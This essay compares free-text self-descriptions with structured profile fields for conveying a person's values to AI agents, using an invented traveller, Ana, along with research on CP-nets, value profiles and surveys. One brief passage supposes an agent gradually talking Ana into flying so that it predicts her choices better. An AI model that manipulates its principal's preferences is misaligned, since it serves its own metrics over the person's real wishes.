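# Free-text self-descriptions and structured fields as ways of telling AI agents what a person values

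## What it means to tell an agent what you value

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task and then carries it out with tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment account. The person it acts for is called the principal. Even a specific request, such as a ticket to Lyon on the 9th, leaves most of the decision open, including the company, price and departure time. To make these choices, the agent needs a description of the principal. This may be a paragraph the principal wrote, a form with checkboxes and numbers, or notes that software compiled from earlier conversations.

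In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an ordinary agent's choice of action *a* as π(*a* | *s*, *h*), where *s* is the state of the world and *h* is the agent's internal state. A personalised agent uses π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* is what this particular user prefers. Two people can then give the same instruction and get different results. The agent only has an estimate of *p*, which can be written down as free text or as structured fields.

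### Preferences and values

A preference ranks options, and a value is whatever makes one option better than another in the person's eyes. For example, a traveller named Ana might leave her bookings to an agent and prefer the train to the plane. She might worry about emissions, hate airports, or like to work at a table on the way. Each reason gives the same ranking, so on most days the agent doesn't need to know which is hers. If the line closes for repairs and the railway offers a coach, the coach would suit her well enough if she worries about emissions or hates airports, but it would be useless if she wants to work at a table. An agent that has only "train over plane" can't tell whether the coach suits her.

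*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference orderings capture what a person chooses but not why. An ordering can show that someone puts health first, but not that they do so to be there for their children. It also doesn't separate values from other influences, so someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether ambition or social pressure drives the choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions have a further problem. A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a score, which assumes that a person can always trade one value against another. Even when people do make such trades, the score doesn't record their reasons.

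Research on aligning AI with human values has mostly ignored the distinction between values and preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably exaggerates this somewhat, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, a method that relies on preferences.

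Free text and forms can each express either values or preferences. "I'd rather take the train" is free text that states a preference without giving a reason, while a form can ask for reasons with a drop-down menu. Edelman and colleagues also criticize free text because it doesn't require any account of what a value is, so a slogan can be entered as easily as a considered conviction. They want structured models that record how values support one another, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

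### Ana's two descriptions

A free-text self-description is a statement in the principal's own words, usually in the first person, of what they value and why. Ana's runs:

> I'd rather take the train, but not when my son is with me. I don't mind paying more so that people are treated decently. Never make me miss Friday dinner with my father.

Structured fields are a fixed list of questions with coded answers, such as checkboxes, limits, rankings and ratings; the list itself is the schema. Ana has filled in four:

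> mode = train; maximum price = 150; ethics = 4 out of 5; blocked = Friday 18:00 to 22:00

The most obvious omission from the fields is Ana's son. An agent that works from "mode = train" will book the train for their summer holiday, the one case where her text rules it out. The ethics rating also omits what Ana means by ethics, which is how companies treat people, so an agent could just as well apply her four points to low emissions.

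The rating also doesn't record how much extra Ana would pay to have cleaners treated well. Suppose one operator charges 90 and pays its cleaners badly, while another charges 130 and treats them well. If the booking software values each point at 5, Ana's rating of 4 is worth 20, which is less than the price difference of 40, so she gets the cheaper ticket. At 15 a point, her rating is worth 60 and she gets the more expensive one. The rating is meant as a weight, a number for how much one attribute counts against the others, but a five-point scale doesn't specify how much money each point is worth.

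The Friday block doesn't show that she is keeping the time free for dinner with her father. A train that arrives at 17:55, an hour from his house, satisfies the field but would make her late. When he is away, the field still rules out a 19:00 train that she would happily take.

Her text also has gaps. "Don't mind paying more" could mean 10 more or 200 more. "Rather" doesn't indicate whether she would accept two extra hours on the train or six. She gives the day of the dinner but not the time. A reader would have to guess the numbers before a search filter could use these sentences.

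A hybrid profile, which contains both free text and structured fields, would give Ana's agent the information about her son and her maximum price of 150. The agent would still have to work out which of her preferences are hard constraints, conditions that no option may break, whatever its other merits. "Never make me miss Friday dinner" is clearly one. The maximum price is less clear, because Ana also writes that she doesn't mind paying more. If the agent finds a decent employer at 160, it can't tell from what she has supplied whether the 150 already includes the extra she is willing to pay.

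Some of these losses come from how Ana's form and paragraph were written. The form's designer could have added "mode when travelling with a child" or split ethics into labour and climate, and Ana could have put "up to 150" in her paragraph. A harder problem is that a schema has no field for a question its designer never thought of. Free text leaves room for the answer, if Ana thinks to write it.

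### Fidelity, misreading and drift

Fidelity is how closely choices made from a description match those the principal would make. To measure it, a tester needs held-out choices, which are real choices by the principal that the agent must predict without having seen them. The agent's score should be compared with test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own earlier answers. Suppose the agent sees the options for 20 of Ana's past trips and picks the ticket she chose in 15. If Ana goes through the same 20 trips a month later and repeats only 17 of her own choices, the agent's 15 should be compared with 17 rather than 20.

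A misreading happens when a reader takes a description to mean something its author did not mean. Ana wrote that she would pay more "so that people are treated decently", and she was thinking of cleaners and train crews. An agent could think she meant passengers, book her into first class for well under 150, and cite her sentence as the reason. Human readers can make the same mistake. For instance, a surrogate, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot, can misread the patient's advance directive, a document stating their wishes about medical care.

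Drift is a growing gap between a description, or the agent's use of it, and what the principal wants now. In March Ana's father joins a choir that meets on Fridays, and dinner moves to Thursday. Ana doesn't update either of her descriptions, so the agent keeps Friday evening free and books her a late train on Thursday, when she now has dinner.

Makers of assistants report similar problems in their own products, mostly with inferred profiles, which are descriptions, in text or fields, that a system derives from a person's behaviour or conversations. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warns users of Google's assistant that it might see hundreds of photos of them at a golf course and assume they love golf, when they go there because they love their son. This would not quite be a misreading, since the photos weren't meant to tell the assistant anything, but it would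 infer a preference without the value behind it. The suggested correction, telling Gemini "I don't like golf", also leaves out that value. It removes the false preference, but an agent with only that note would have no reason to keep Saturday free for the son's tournament.

In an example of drift from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT relies on stale memory and recommends all-night takeaways in Singapore to a user whose trip is over. The company's newer system rewrites "going to Singapore in July" as "went to Singapore" once the trip ends. A trip has dates, so this is about the easiest kind of drift to catch. The software has no such cue about the choir unless Ana mentions it.

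### Four things that vary together

Few studies compare the fidelity of text and fields by changing only the format. The amount of information, the author and the reader tend to change too. For example, an hour of talk conveys more than six ticked boxes. The principal may write the description alone, an interviewer may draw it out, or a system may infer it. The reader may be conventional software, a language model or a human being.

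An invented study shows the damage. Researchers interview 100 people and give the write-ups to a language model, which predicts 74% of their held-out choices. The same people tick six boxes, and a simple matching program predicts 61% from those. The researchers announce that text beats fields by 13 points. A sceptical colleague then runs the steps in between, changing one thing at a time:

| Description | Author | Reader | Correct predictions |
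|---|---|---|---|
| Six fields | Principal | Matching program | 61% |
| Six fields | Principal | Language model | 68% |
| Forty fields | Principal | Language model | 71% |
| Forty fields | Interviewer | Language model | 73% |
| Text with the content of those forty fields | Interviewer | Language model | 74% |

In these figures, the better reader accounts for 7 of the 13 points, the extra information for 3, the interviewer for 2 and the format for 1. With other figures, the format might have accounted for most of the difference. Published comparisons often include only the first and last rows, which can't distinguish between these cases. Even with the full table, the points credited to each change depend on the order of the steps. The matching program can't read prose, so no experiment could measure what text adds for it.

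Ana's own text and fields would make a bad experiment for the same reason. The ceiling of 150 appears only in the fields and her son only in the text, so comparing the two would test differences in information as well as format.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, argue for plain language as the common format for preferences, because a person can inspect and edit it and any model can use it. Their texts were not self-descriptions, though. A model inferred them from records of what people had chosen and passed over, and in preparing its training data the researchers threw out summaries that failed to predict the person's actual choice. The gains from these summaries ranged from 0.76% to 8.70%, depending on the task and on which model read them. Because both varied, the spread can't be attributed to the reading model alone,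 but a more than tenfold difference within one format is reason enough to distrust any single figure for how well text works. Liu and colleagues also argue mainly against vectors, which are lists of numbers inside a model that no person can read, and not against forms like Ana's.

### Where current assistants keep each format

In 2026, Ana could put her paragraph in a consumer assistant's settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, and she needs fewer than 200. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a similar account-wide box, "Instructions for Claude". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". The first is a rule and the second is a fact, and neither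 includes a reason. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises users to put stable preferences in the instructions and the current task in the chat. Ana's rule about her son would therefore go in the instructions, and the news that he is coming along this time would go in the chat.

Finding a place for her structured fields is harder. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists coded settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. These work alongside custom instructions and memory, so together they form a kind of hybrid profile. But the coded settings control how the assistant talks, and none of them can record a price ceiling.

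Developers who build their own agents can define the fields in a profile store, a database of facts about each user. In Google Cloud's *Memory Profiles*, the developer sets a schema and a language model fills it in from conversation. "Only information that aligns with the schema will be extracted", so the profile would omit Ana's son unless the developer had included a field for him, although by default the system also keeps free-text memories. In Google Cloud's example, a user asks for career recommendations "for students that specialize in Python", and the software sets the user's job status to "student", although a lecturer could have asked the same question.

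The *User Profile* documentation for Agno, another toolkit for building agents, recommends fields for names, roles and preferences with defined values, and free text for observations like "prefers detailed explanations". Agno then pastes the fields into the model's instructions as lines of text, so the model processes fields and prose in much the same way. Putting a limit in a field does not by itself make it a hard constraint.

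A constraint is hard when software enforces it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes this distinction for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users write standing instructions in plain-text files named CLAUDE.md, which the model treats as "context, not enforced configuration"; it may fail to follow vague instructions, and if two conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. Rules in the settings, by contrast, block particular tools, commands or files regardless of what the model tries to do. If Ana's agent worked this way, her "never" would be a strong request, and her Friday evenings would be safe only if the booking tool itself rejected those hours.

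Memory features add inferred profiles. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which are the user's direct guidance, from memory, which develops across conversations and other sources such as files and connected email. Google likewise personalises Gemini from past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, sorted by topic, that chat shares with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The user can read, edit or delete each file, much as some recommender systems let people correct their profiles. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this memory leaves out health, religious beliefs and politics by default. These subjects are central to many people's values, so a user who wants the agent to take account of them has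 to turn on the setting that includes them or write them into the instructions.

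## Deciding what the description must carry

An agent can act only on distinctions that the description can express. The four fields on Ana's form can't express that she prefers to travel differently when her son is with her. Finer scales would not help, because the obstacle is the arithmetic that booking software uses to combine the fields.

### What fields can express

Most forms of this kind use hard constraints, rankings and weights. A hard constraint, such as a maximum price, removes options from the list. A ranking puts the possible values of one attribute in order, such as train, then coach, then plane, but it doesn't indicate how far apart they are. Weights do, and they let software calculate a score for every ticket:

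*u*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x* is a ticket and *x*ᵢ is its value on attribute *i*, such as its price. The function *v*ᵢ scores how good that value is, *w*ᵢ is the attribute's weight, and Σ adds up the results for all the attributes.

If each unit of price counts as minus 1 and decent treatment counts as 1, the weight on decent treatment is the most Ana would pay for it. In the earlier choice between two operators, she gets the decent one if that weight is above 40.

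The formula can rank thousands of tickets with just ten weights and ten scales. But it works only if each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the other attributes are. Ana's preferences don't meet even the weaker condition that decision analysts call preferential independence, which requires a person's order of preference on one attribute to stay the same when the others change.

### Why no weights fit Ana

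Ana would rather take the train, but not when her son is with her. Consider a train ticket and a plane ticket that are identical in every other respect. When she travels alone, all the other attributes add the same amount, *R*, to both scores. To get her preference right, the formula needs

*w* *v*(train) + *R* > *w* *v*(plane) + *R*, and therefore *w* *v*(train) > *w* *v*(plane).

When her son comes along, the other attributes may add a different amount, *R*′, but it is still the same for both tickets:

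*w* *v*(plane) + *R*′ > *w* *v*(train) + *R*′, and therefore *w* *v*(plane) > *w* *v*(train).

The two conclusions can't both be true, so no choice of weights or scales will work. A new "son present" field would not help, because it would add the same number to both scores and cancel out.

A designer can avoid this problem by changing the attributes. One option is a combined attribute with four values: train alone, plane alone, train with son, plane with son. Another is an attribute such as "how hard the journey is on the people travelling", on which a train would score differently depending on who is on it. Addition then works again, but only because the designer already knew about the exception and built it into the attribute.

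### Conditional preferences and what they cost

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a format that stores such exceptions directly, the conditional preference network or CP-net. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect her preference, which they call its parents. She then puts the values in order for every combination of the parents' values. Ana's table for transport has one parent and two rows:

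| Who is travelling | Order |
|---|---|
| Ana alone | Train over plane |
| Ana and her son | Plane over train |

Each row applies when everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

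To make the repair, Ana only has to answer one question about what her preference depends on and give two orderings instead of one. But each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so if heavy luggage and night travel also mattered, she would have eight to fill in. A form with *n* yes-or-no attributes, each depending on at most *k* others, can need up to (*n* − *k*)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1 rows. With ten attributes, the maximum is 10 rows if nothing depends on anything else, 19 if each attribute depends on at most one other, 63 if the limit is three, and 1,023 if there is no limit.

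When software has to discover the conditions by itself, the burden is the number of questions a person must answer. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study software that asks people to choose between two options differing in a single attribute. They prove that the VC dimension of these networks, a measure of how many different patterns of answers they can fit, is at least as large as the number of rows just given. By a classical result, the number of questions needed in the worst case is at least 0.415 times the VC dimension. For ten attributes, the worst case therefore takes at least 27 questions if each attribute can have up to three conditions, and at least 425 if there is no limit.

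These figures are for recovering every preference exactly, and an agent choosing among tonight's tickets needs to know much less. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking only until the list is short enough, and warn that unnecessary questions annoy people. Software might still go through many comparisons before it learned about Ana's son, whom she can mention in eight words.

A CP-net also doesn't record how much of one thing a person would give up for another. If Ana prefers trains to planes and low prices to high ones, the network can't rank an expensive train against a cheap plane. An extension called the TCP-net can record that one feature matters more than another, for example that a good seat matters more than the carrier on a night flight, but not how much more.

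Comparing trips with and without her son can also make Ana's preferences circular. Suppose the network records that she is indifferent between travelling alone and travelling with him. Then train alone ranks above plane alone, which ties with plane with son. That ranks above train with son, which ties with train alone, so the ranking is circular. To avoid this, the agent should treat his presence or absence as fixed for each trip and compare only tickets for the same travellers.

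### What text adds and what it leaves open

Text can guide an agent in cases that neither Ana nor the form's designer foresaw. Her phrase "so that people are treated decently" comes from a paragraph about trains, but an agent could apply it to a hotel, a courier or a kind of transport that didn't exist when she wrote it. An agent can also extend an exception to new cases. Ana didn't mention coaches, but the agent can at least infer from her remark about her son that a long coach ride with him may be a bad idea.

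The same sentence implies that the formula's weight on decent treatment is above zero, but not how large it is. Ana could add a number, although people have limited insight into the weights behind their own choices.

Edelman and colleagues give an example in which the values are left open. An assistant is instructed to "be helpful to users," and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without answering, and all three fit the instruction. Adding "but be safe" after some mishap might make the assistant refuse all medical advice. They conclude that text has no internal structure from which anyone could predict how two principles will interact. This is true of a bare principle, but less true of a paragraph like Ana's, which states the exception about her son together with the preference it limits.

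### Examples, text and formulas

Text can contain numbers and even formulas, which suggests that it can carry at least as much as any set of fields. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, make this into a general argument and add past judgments at the top:

*I*(*Y*; examples) ≥ *I*(*Y*; text) ≥ *I*(*Y*; formula)

*Y* is the judgment to predict, and *I* is the amount of information that each representation contains about it. The left-hand step follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a source can't create information about something else. For example, a summary of Ana's 20 bookings can't contain any information about her next one that the bookings don't. The right-hand step holds because every formula is a string of symbols, and therefore a text, while many sentences have no equivalent formula.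 This step compares the best possible text with the best possible formula, so a person's actual fields can still contain something their actual paragraph leaves out, as Ana's do with her limit of 150.

To measure the two gaps, Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They took the judgments from what had happened to each text, such as whether a paper won a prize, an editor put an article on the homepage, or readers voted for a joke, rather than asking people for ratings. They built three predictors for each of the 42 resulting prediction tasks. The first used only programs, such as a check that software tests pass. The second added written criteria applied by a language model, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". They trained the third, the full model, directly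 on the texts and their outcomes, with the criterion scores as additional input.

Each predictor's score is how often it ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 improvement over guessing, or about 57%.

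Across whole fields, written criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. They did badly even on some tasks where one would expect them to do well. On a mathematics forum, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept, scoring 0.55 or less, against about 0.65 for written criteria.

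The missing part may be easy to put into words, and the search may just not have found them. On the story votes, though, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers' extrapolation levels off at 0.668. Better wording would have added at most 0.05 and a better judge at most 0.031. These results are good evidence that more criteria of the same kind would help little, but weaker evidence that the remainder can't be stated at all, because software found or collected all the criteria and no expert in any of the fields wrote a set for the study.

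These percentages don't apply to Ana. The study measures what groups of people agree on, and its model puts personal taste in the same term as noise. It also covers creative work, where much depends on style, while a train ticket has a price and a departure time. And the full models usually learned from thousands of texts, but Ana's agent has only 20 bookings to learn from.

The inequality limits self-descriptions less, because it applies to text that somebody derived from the examples. Ana writes from what she knows about herself. If she has not yet travelled with her son, her paragraph still contains the exception, even though no record of her bookings does.

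It also assumes a reader who can extract everything the examples contain. Decoding a secret message adds no information, but most people would rather have the decoded version. Similarly, an agent might not work out from 20 bookings that the three flights were the trips with her son, but it would understand if she told it. What a reader already knows matters too. Some of the best criteria for jokes were as vague as "virality", and Spangher and colleagues think language models can apply them because of what they learned in training.

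### Value profiles

Measuring what a particular reader can get out of a description would avoid this difficulty. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call this usable information in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They train one language model to predict people's ratings without any information about the person, and another with a description of the person. The loss for each rating is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Usable information is how much the description lowers the average loss on people who were not in the training data.

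Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss is 1.00 with no description, 0.90 with examples of the person's earlier ratings, and 0.92 with a text. The examples then contain 0.10 of usable information and the text contains 0.08, so the text has kept 80% of the usable information in the examples.

The texts were value profiles, short accounts of the values that might explain a person's ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote them after reading some of those ratings, and a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, used them to predict the rest. The researchers ran this on six datasets:

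| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| Prism | Chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 |

The two smallest datasets gave noisy results, so the main findings come from the other four. Examples were generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographic details such as political affiliation. The profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the examples. On OpinionQA, however, demographic details were more informative than profiles, probably because political affiliation strongly predicts answers to a political survey.

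Demographics were the only structured fields in this comparison, and they contain different information from a profile of someone's values. The result therefore doesn't show that text is a better format than fields, since a form asking about the same values might have done as well as the profiles. The best predictions generally came from combining profiles and demographics.

A profile may also contain little information specific to the individual. When the researchers sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile, predictions for DICES and OpinionQA were about as good as with personal profiles. On those questions, a profile seems mostly to convey which of a few groups someone belongs to. The shared profiles did noticeably worse than personal ones on the other two large datasets.

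Sorensen and colleagues mention that one could ask people for a profile directly, but they tested only profiles inferred from ratings. The 70% is therefore limited evidence about a paragraph like Ana's. She can include things that a model couldn't infer from her ratings, but she can also be wrong about herself.

### The dispute over preferences and values

Usable information scores a description by how well it predicts what people choose. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Concepts such as "decent" and "healthy" are "thick" because they both describe an option and evaluate it. In their model of a decision, a person evaluates the options by several thick concepts, weighs the results against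 each other where she can, and then chooses.

Sometimes a person can't weigh her values against each other. One paper gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and yet not consider them equal. A utility function scores both options anyway, so an agent using one would choose between them. A format that can leave the pair unranked, such as a CP-net, would show the agent where to stop and ask. The same paper acknowledges that utility functions have the advantage of being compact, and that a full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and of little help in a new situation.

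Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote a paper with Edelman and many others, who are as critical of loose text as of utility functions. They propose "thick models of value" instead, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. A model might accept only things that are part of living well, and reject mere means such as acquiring wealth. Or it might accept a new value only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one.

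Their main example is an interview method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model asks people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method records what people would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is compassionate, rather than slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Ana's entry might be "whether the cleaners have secure jobs", which would stop an agent from booking her into first class. But the method leaves out anything merely instrumental, such as her spending limit of 150, so an agent with a perfect account of Ana's values would still not know how much it could spend.

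Defenders of preferences have tried to answer the criticism by discounting some choices, such as those made under addiction, or by counting only what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that preferences can't settle this. They are right, but their point shows only that preferences need a supplement. Poor data may also be part of the problem. According to Smart and colleagues, many preference datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations in which people pick the less absurd of two unrealistic replies.

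A defender of plain text can say that the agent should ask when something is unclear. Edelman and colleagues reply that without some account of what a value is, the agent can't tell when it has an adequate answer. This seems too strong for an agent like Ana's, which needs no theory of value to check whether a new answer helps it predict her held-out choices. But the check can't distinguish between concern about emissions, hatred of airports and the wish for a table when all three predict the train equally well. The held-out choices should therefore include some, like the replacement coach, where these reasons lead to different tickets.

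*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, also rejects preference matching, but for a different reason. It argues that even coherent preferences often damage society, and that a fuller description of someone's values would not change that. It proposes a minimum set of constraints that no AI system may violate, with room for different values within them. These constraints would limit what the agent may do for Ana but would not help it find out what she wants.

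*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interacting with AI systems, so a description made at one moment, whether a form or a paragraph, can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If so, a system can also satisfy someone's preferences by changing them. An agent that has gradually talked Ana into flying will predict her flights very well, so at least some of the held-out choices should date from before she began using it.

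## Asking the person: open questions, forms and sliders

The usual way for Ana's agent to get a description of what she values is to ask her. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments which suggest that people often work out their preferences while answering, rather than reporting ones they already had. If so, the way a form asks a question will often help determine the answer.

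### Two ways of asking, two rankings

Standard theories of choice assume that equivalent questions produce the same ranking, whatever form the answer takes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this assumption in a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets such as this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, 1 time in 12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 |

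The safe bet and the long shot each gain 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case participants behaved differently around psychologists, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that a settings page would not give Ana.

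Slovic attributes these reversals to people giving more weight to whatever comes in the same units as the answer. When asked for a price, they focus more on the payoffs, which are also in money. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week of cinema visits or a dinner for two instead of money. Reversals also occur without gambling. In one experiment, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher price on the $2,500.

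Ana's form asks for a maximum price, so it may make her focus more on money than she does when looking at actual tickets. She might type 150 and then happily pick a ticket at 165. Slovic doesn't assume that the choice is her true preference and the price she typed is a mistake. But the agent will be choosing tickets for her, so there is a practical reason to ask her to choose between tickets.

### How well people know their own reasons

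If asked why she chose a ticket, Ana may also give the wrong reason. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments, and that they explain their choices using a theory of what would plausibly have mattered. Such an explanation can be right, but it will be wrong if the real influence was something less obvious. Ana might say that she took the 10:15 because it was quick, when she took it because it was at the top of the screen.

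Researchers can test a similar kind of self-knowledge with numbers, using a method called policy capturing. Suppose Ana gives each of 40 invented tickets a score out of 100. The tickets vary in price, journey time and how the operator treats its staff, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce her scores. If an extra hour lowers a ticket's score by 8 points and a decent employer raises it by 4, then time matters more to her scores than she would have guessed from her own paragraph. Slovic and Lichtenstein compared stated weights with those recovered by regression as early as 1971, and work of this kind has found that the two agree only partly.

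Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, point out that a poor match can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. Ana might score so inconsistently that no set of weights describes her well. Or the analyst might have measured the wrong thing, for instance by using published wages to measure "decent treatment" when Ana judges it by how the crew seem to get on.

Relying only on people's choices can also mislead. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies both politely ask what this means, and a human judge prefers the longer one. An observer might conclude that the judge likes detail, but the judge wrote that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. So even if people are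 unreliable about what causes their choices, the reasons they give can rule out explanations that fit the choice equally well.

### What lists add and blank boxes miss

Survey researchers have compared fixed lists with blank boxes for decades. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, by Schuman and Presser, describes a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% of people picked it. When people had to supply their own answer, 4.6% mentioned it, according to the online psychology text *Other Problems with Polls*. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott found the same pattern in 1987 when they asked about important events of the century. Few people named the invention of the computer unprompted, but many chose it from a list.

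The list may have reminded people of something they cared about all along, or it may have offered a phrase that sounds good and is hard to reject, so neither figure is simply the true one. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, warns against both taking any single percentage as a literal picture of opinion and dismissing surveys as worthless. He would rather have two versions of a question, because he learns something different from each. If Ana ticks "staff conditions" on a list but never mentions them in her own words, her agent can infer that she approves of decent conditions, but not whether she would think of them when buying a ticket.

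Answers to open questions also depend on how the question is worded. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned each of 906 Americans one of four open questions about the most important problem. Asked about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment, and 49% named the economy or unemployment. The share naming the environment was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. Asked about the most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named the environment and 10% named the economy. A telephone survey found a similar increase in mentions of the environment, from 2% to 21%.

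Part of this is people answering the question they were asked, since a problem can be more serious for the world than for one country. But a pollster who had asked only the usual question might have concluded that hardly anyone cared about the environment. The question "What matters to you when you travel?" could mislead in the same way. Ana might write about trains and forget to mention her Friday dinner, because she wouldn't connect it with travel until a booking conflicted with it.

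Critics of open questions also suspect that they measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers them, and that the few who skip them seem uninterested in the particular subject rather than unable to reply. The effort they require is a more serious problem. Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, note that open questions take more thought, which helps explain why surveys use fewer of them than they once did.

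*ProCompNav* (2026), a study of agents that look for a particular object someone has asked for, shows that people may write very little when asked open questions. All 20 people in its test preferred yes-or-no questions, which took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer, compared with 9.3 for open ones. About 89% of the open answers in Korean were three words or shorter, whereas language models simulating users had written much longer replies. Methods tested only on such simulated users may therefore rely on far more text than people will write.

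### Sliders, requests and ratings in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains slider ratings, free text and later judgments from the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values and guiding principles in life in one blank box, and how an AI should behave in another. They also used sliders from 0 to 100, with the numbers hidden, to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. Each person was then asked to hold six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each reply and later wrote feedback on the whole conversation.

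The sliders let people rate everything as important, which shows little about what they would give up. Average importance was between 86 and 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. The survey also had an "Other" box, which 332 people, more than one in five, used to add something to the list.

Chen and colleagues took 1,396 of these participants and 29,347 of the replies they had rated, and asked whether people reward what they call important. They measured twelve features of each reply. Seven were text measures of attributes on the sliders, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for "factual and informative". The other five, including length, were things no slider had mentioned. In simplified form, their test was

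rating = *c* + Σ (*β*ₖ + *γ*ₖ *S*ₖ) *x*ₖ

*c* is a baseline for the conversation, and *x*ₖ is how much of feature *k* a reply has compared with the other replies to the same message. *S*ₖ is how important the person rated the matching attribute, relative to their other sliders. *β*ₖ is the weight an average person gives the feature, and *γ*ₖ is the extra weight given by people who rated the attribute more important. The full version also adjusts for which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen.

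If the sliders predicted behaviour, *γ* would be clearly positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. By comparison, a reply one standard deviation longer than the competing replies was rated 5.56 points higher, although none of the sliders covered length.

The text measures were poor, so this result may not show a failure of self-knowledge. Counts of figures and capitalised words barely predicted which replies people perceived as factual, though length was a better predictor. The researchers therefore also calculated how strongly other participants thought each of the 21 models showed each attribute. People who prioritised an attribute did favour the models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average *γ* of 0.85 (standard error 0.23), compared with 0.00 for the text measures tested alongside.

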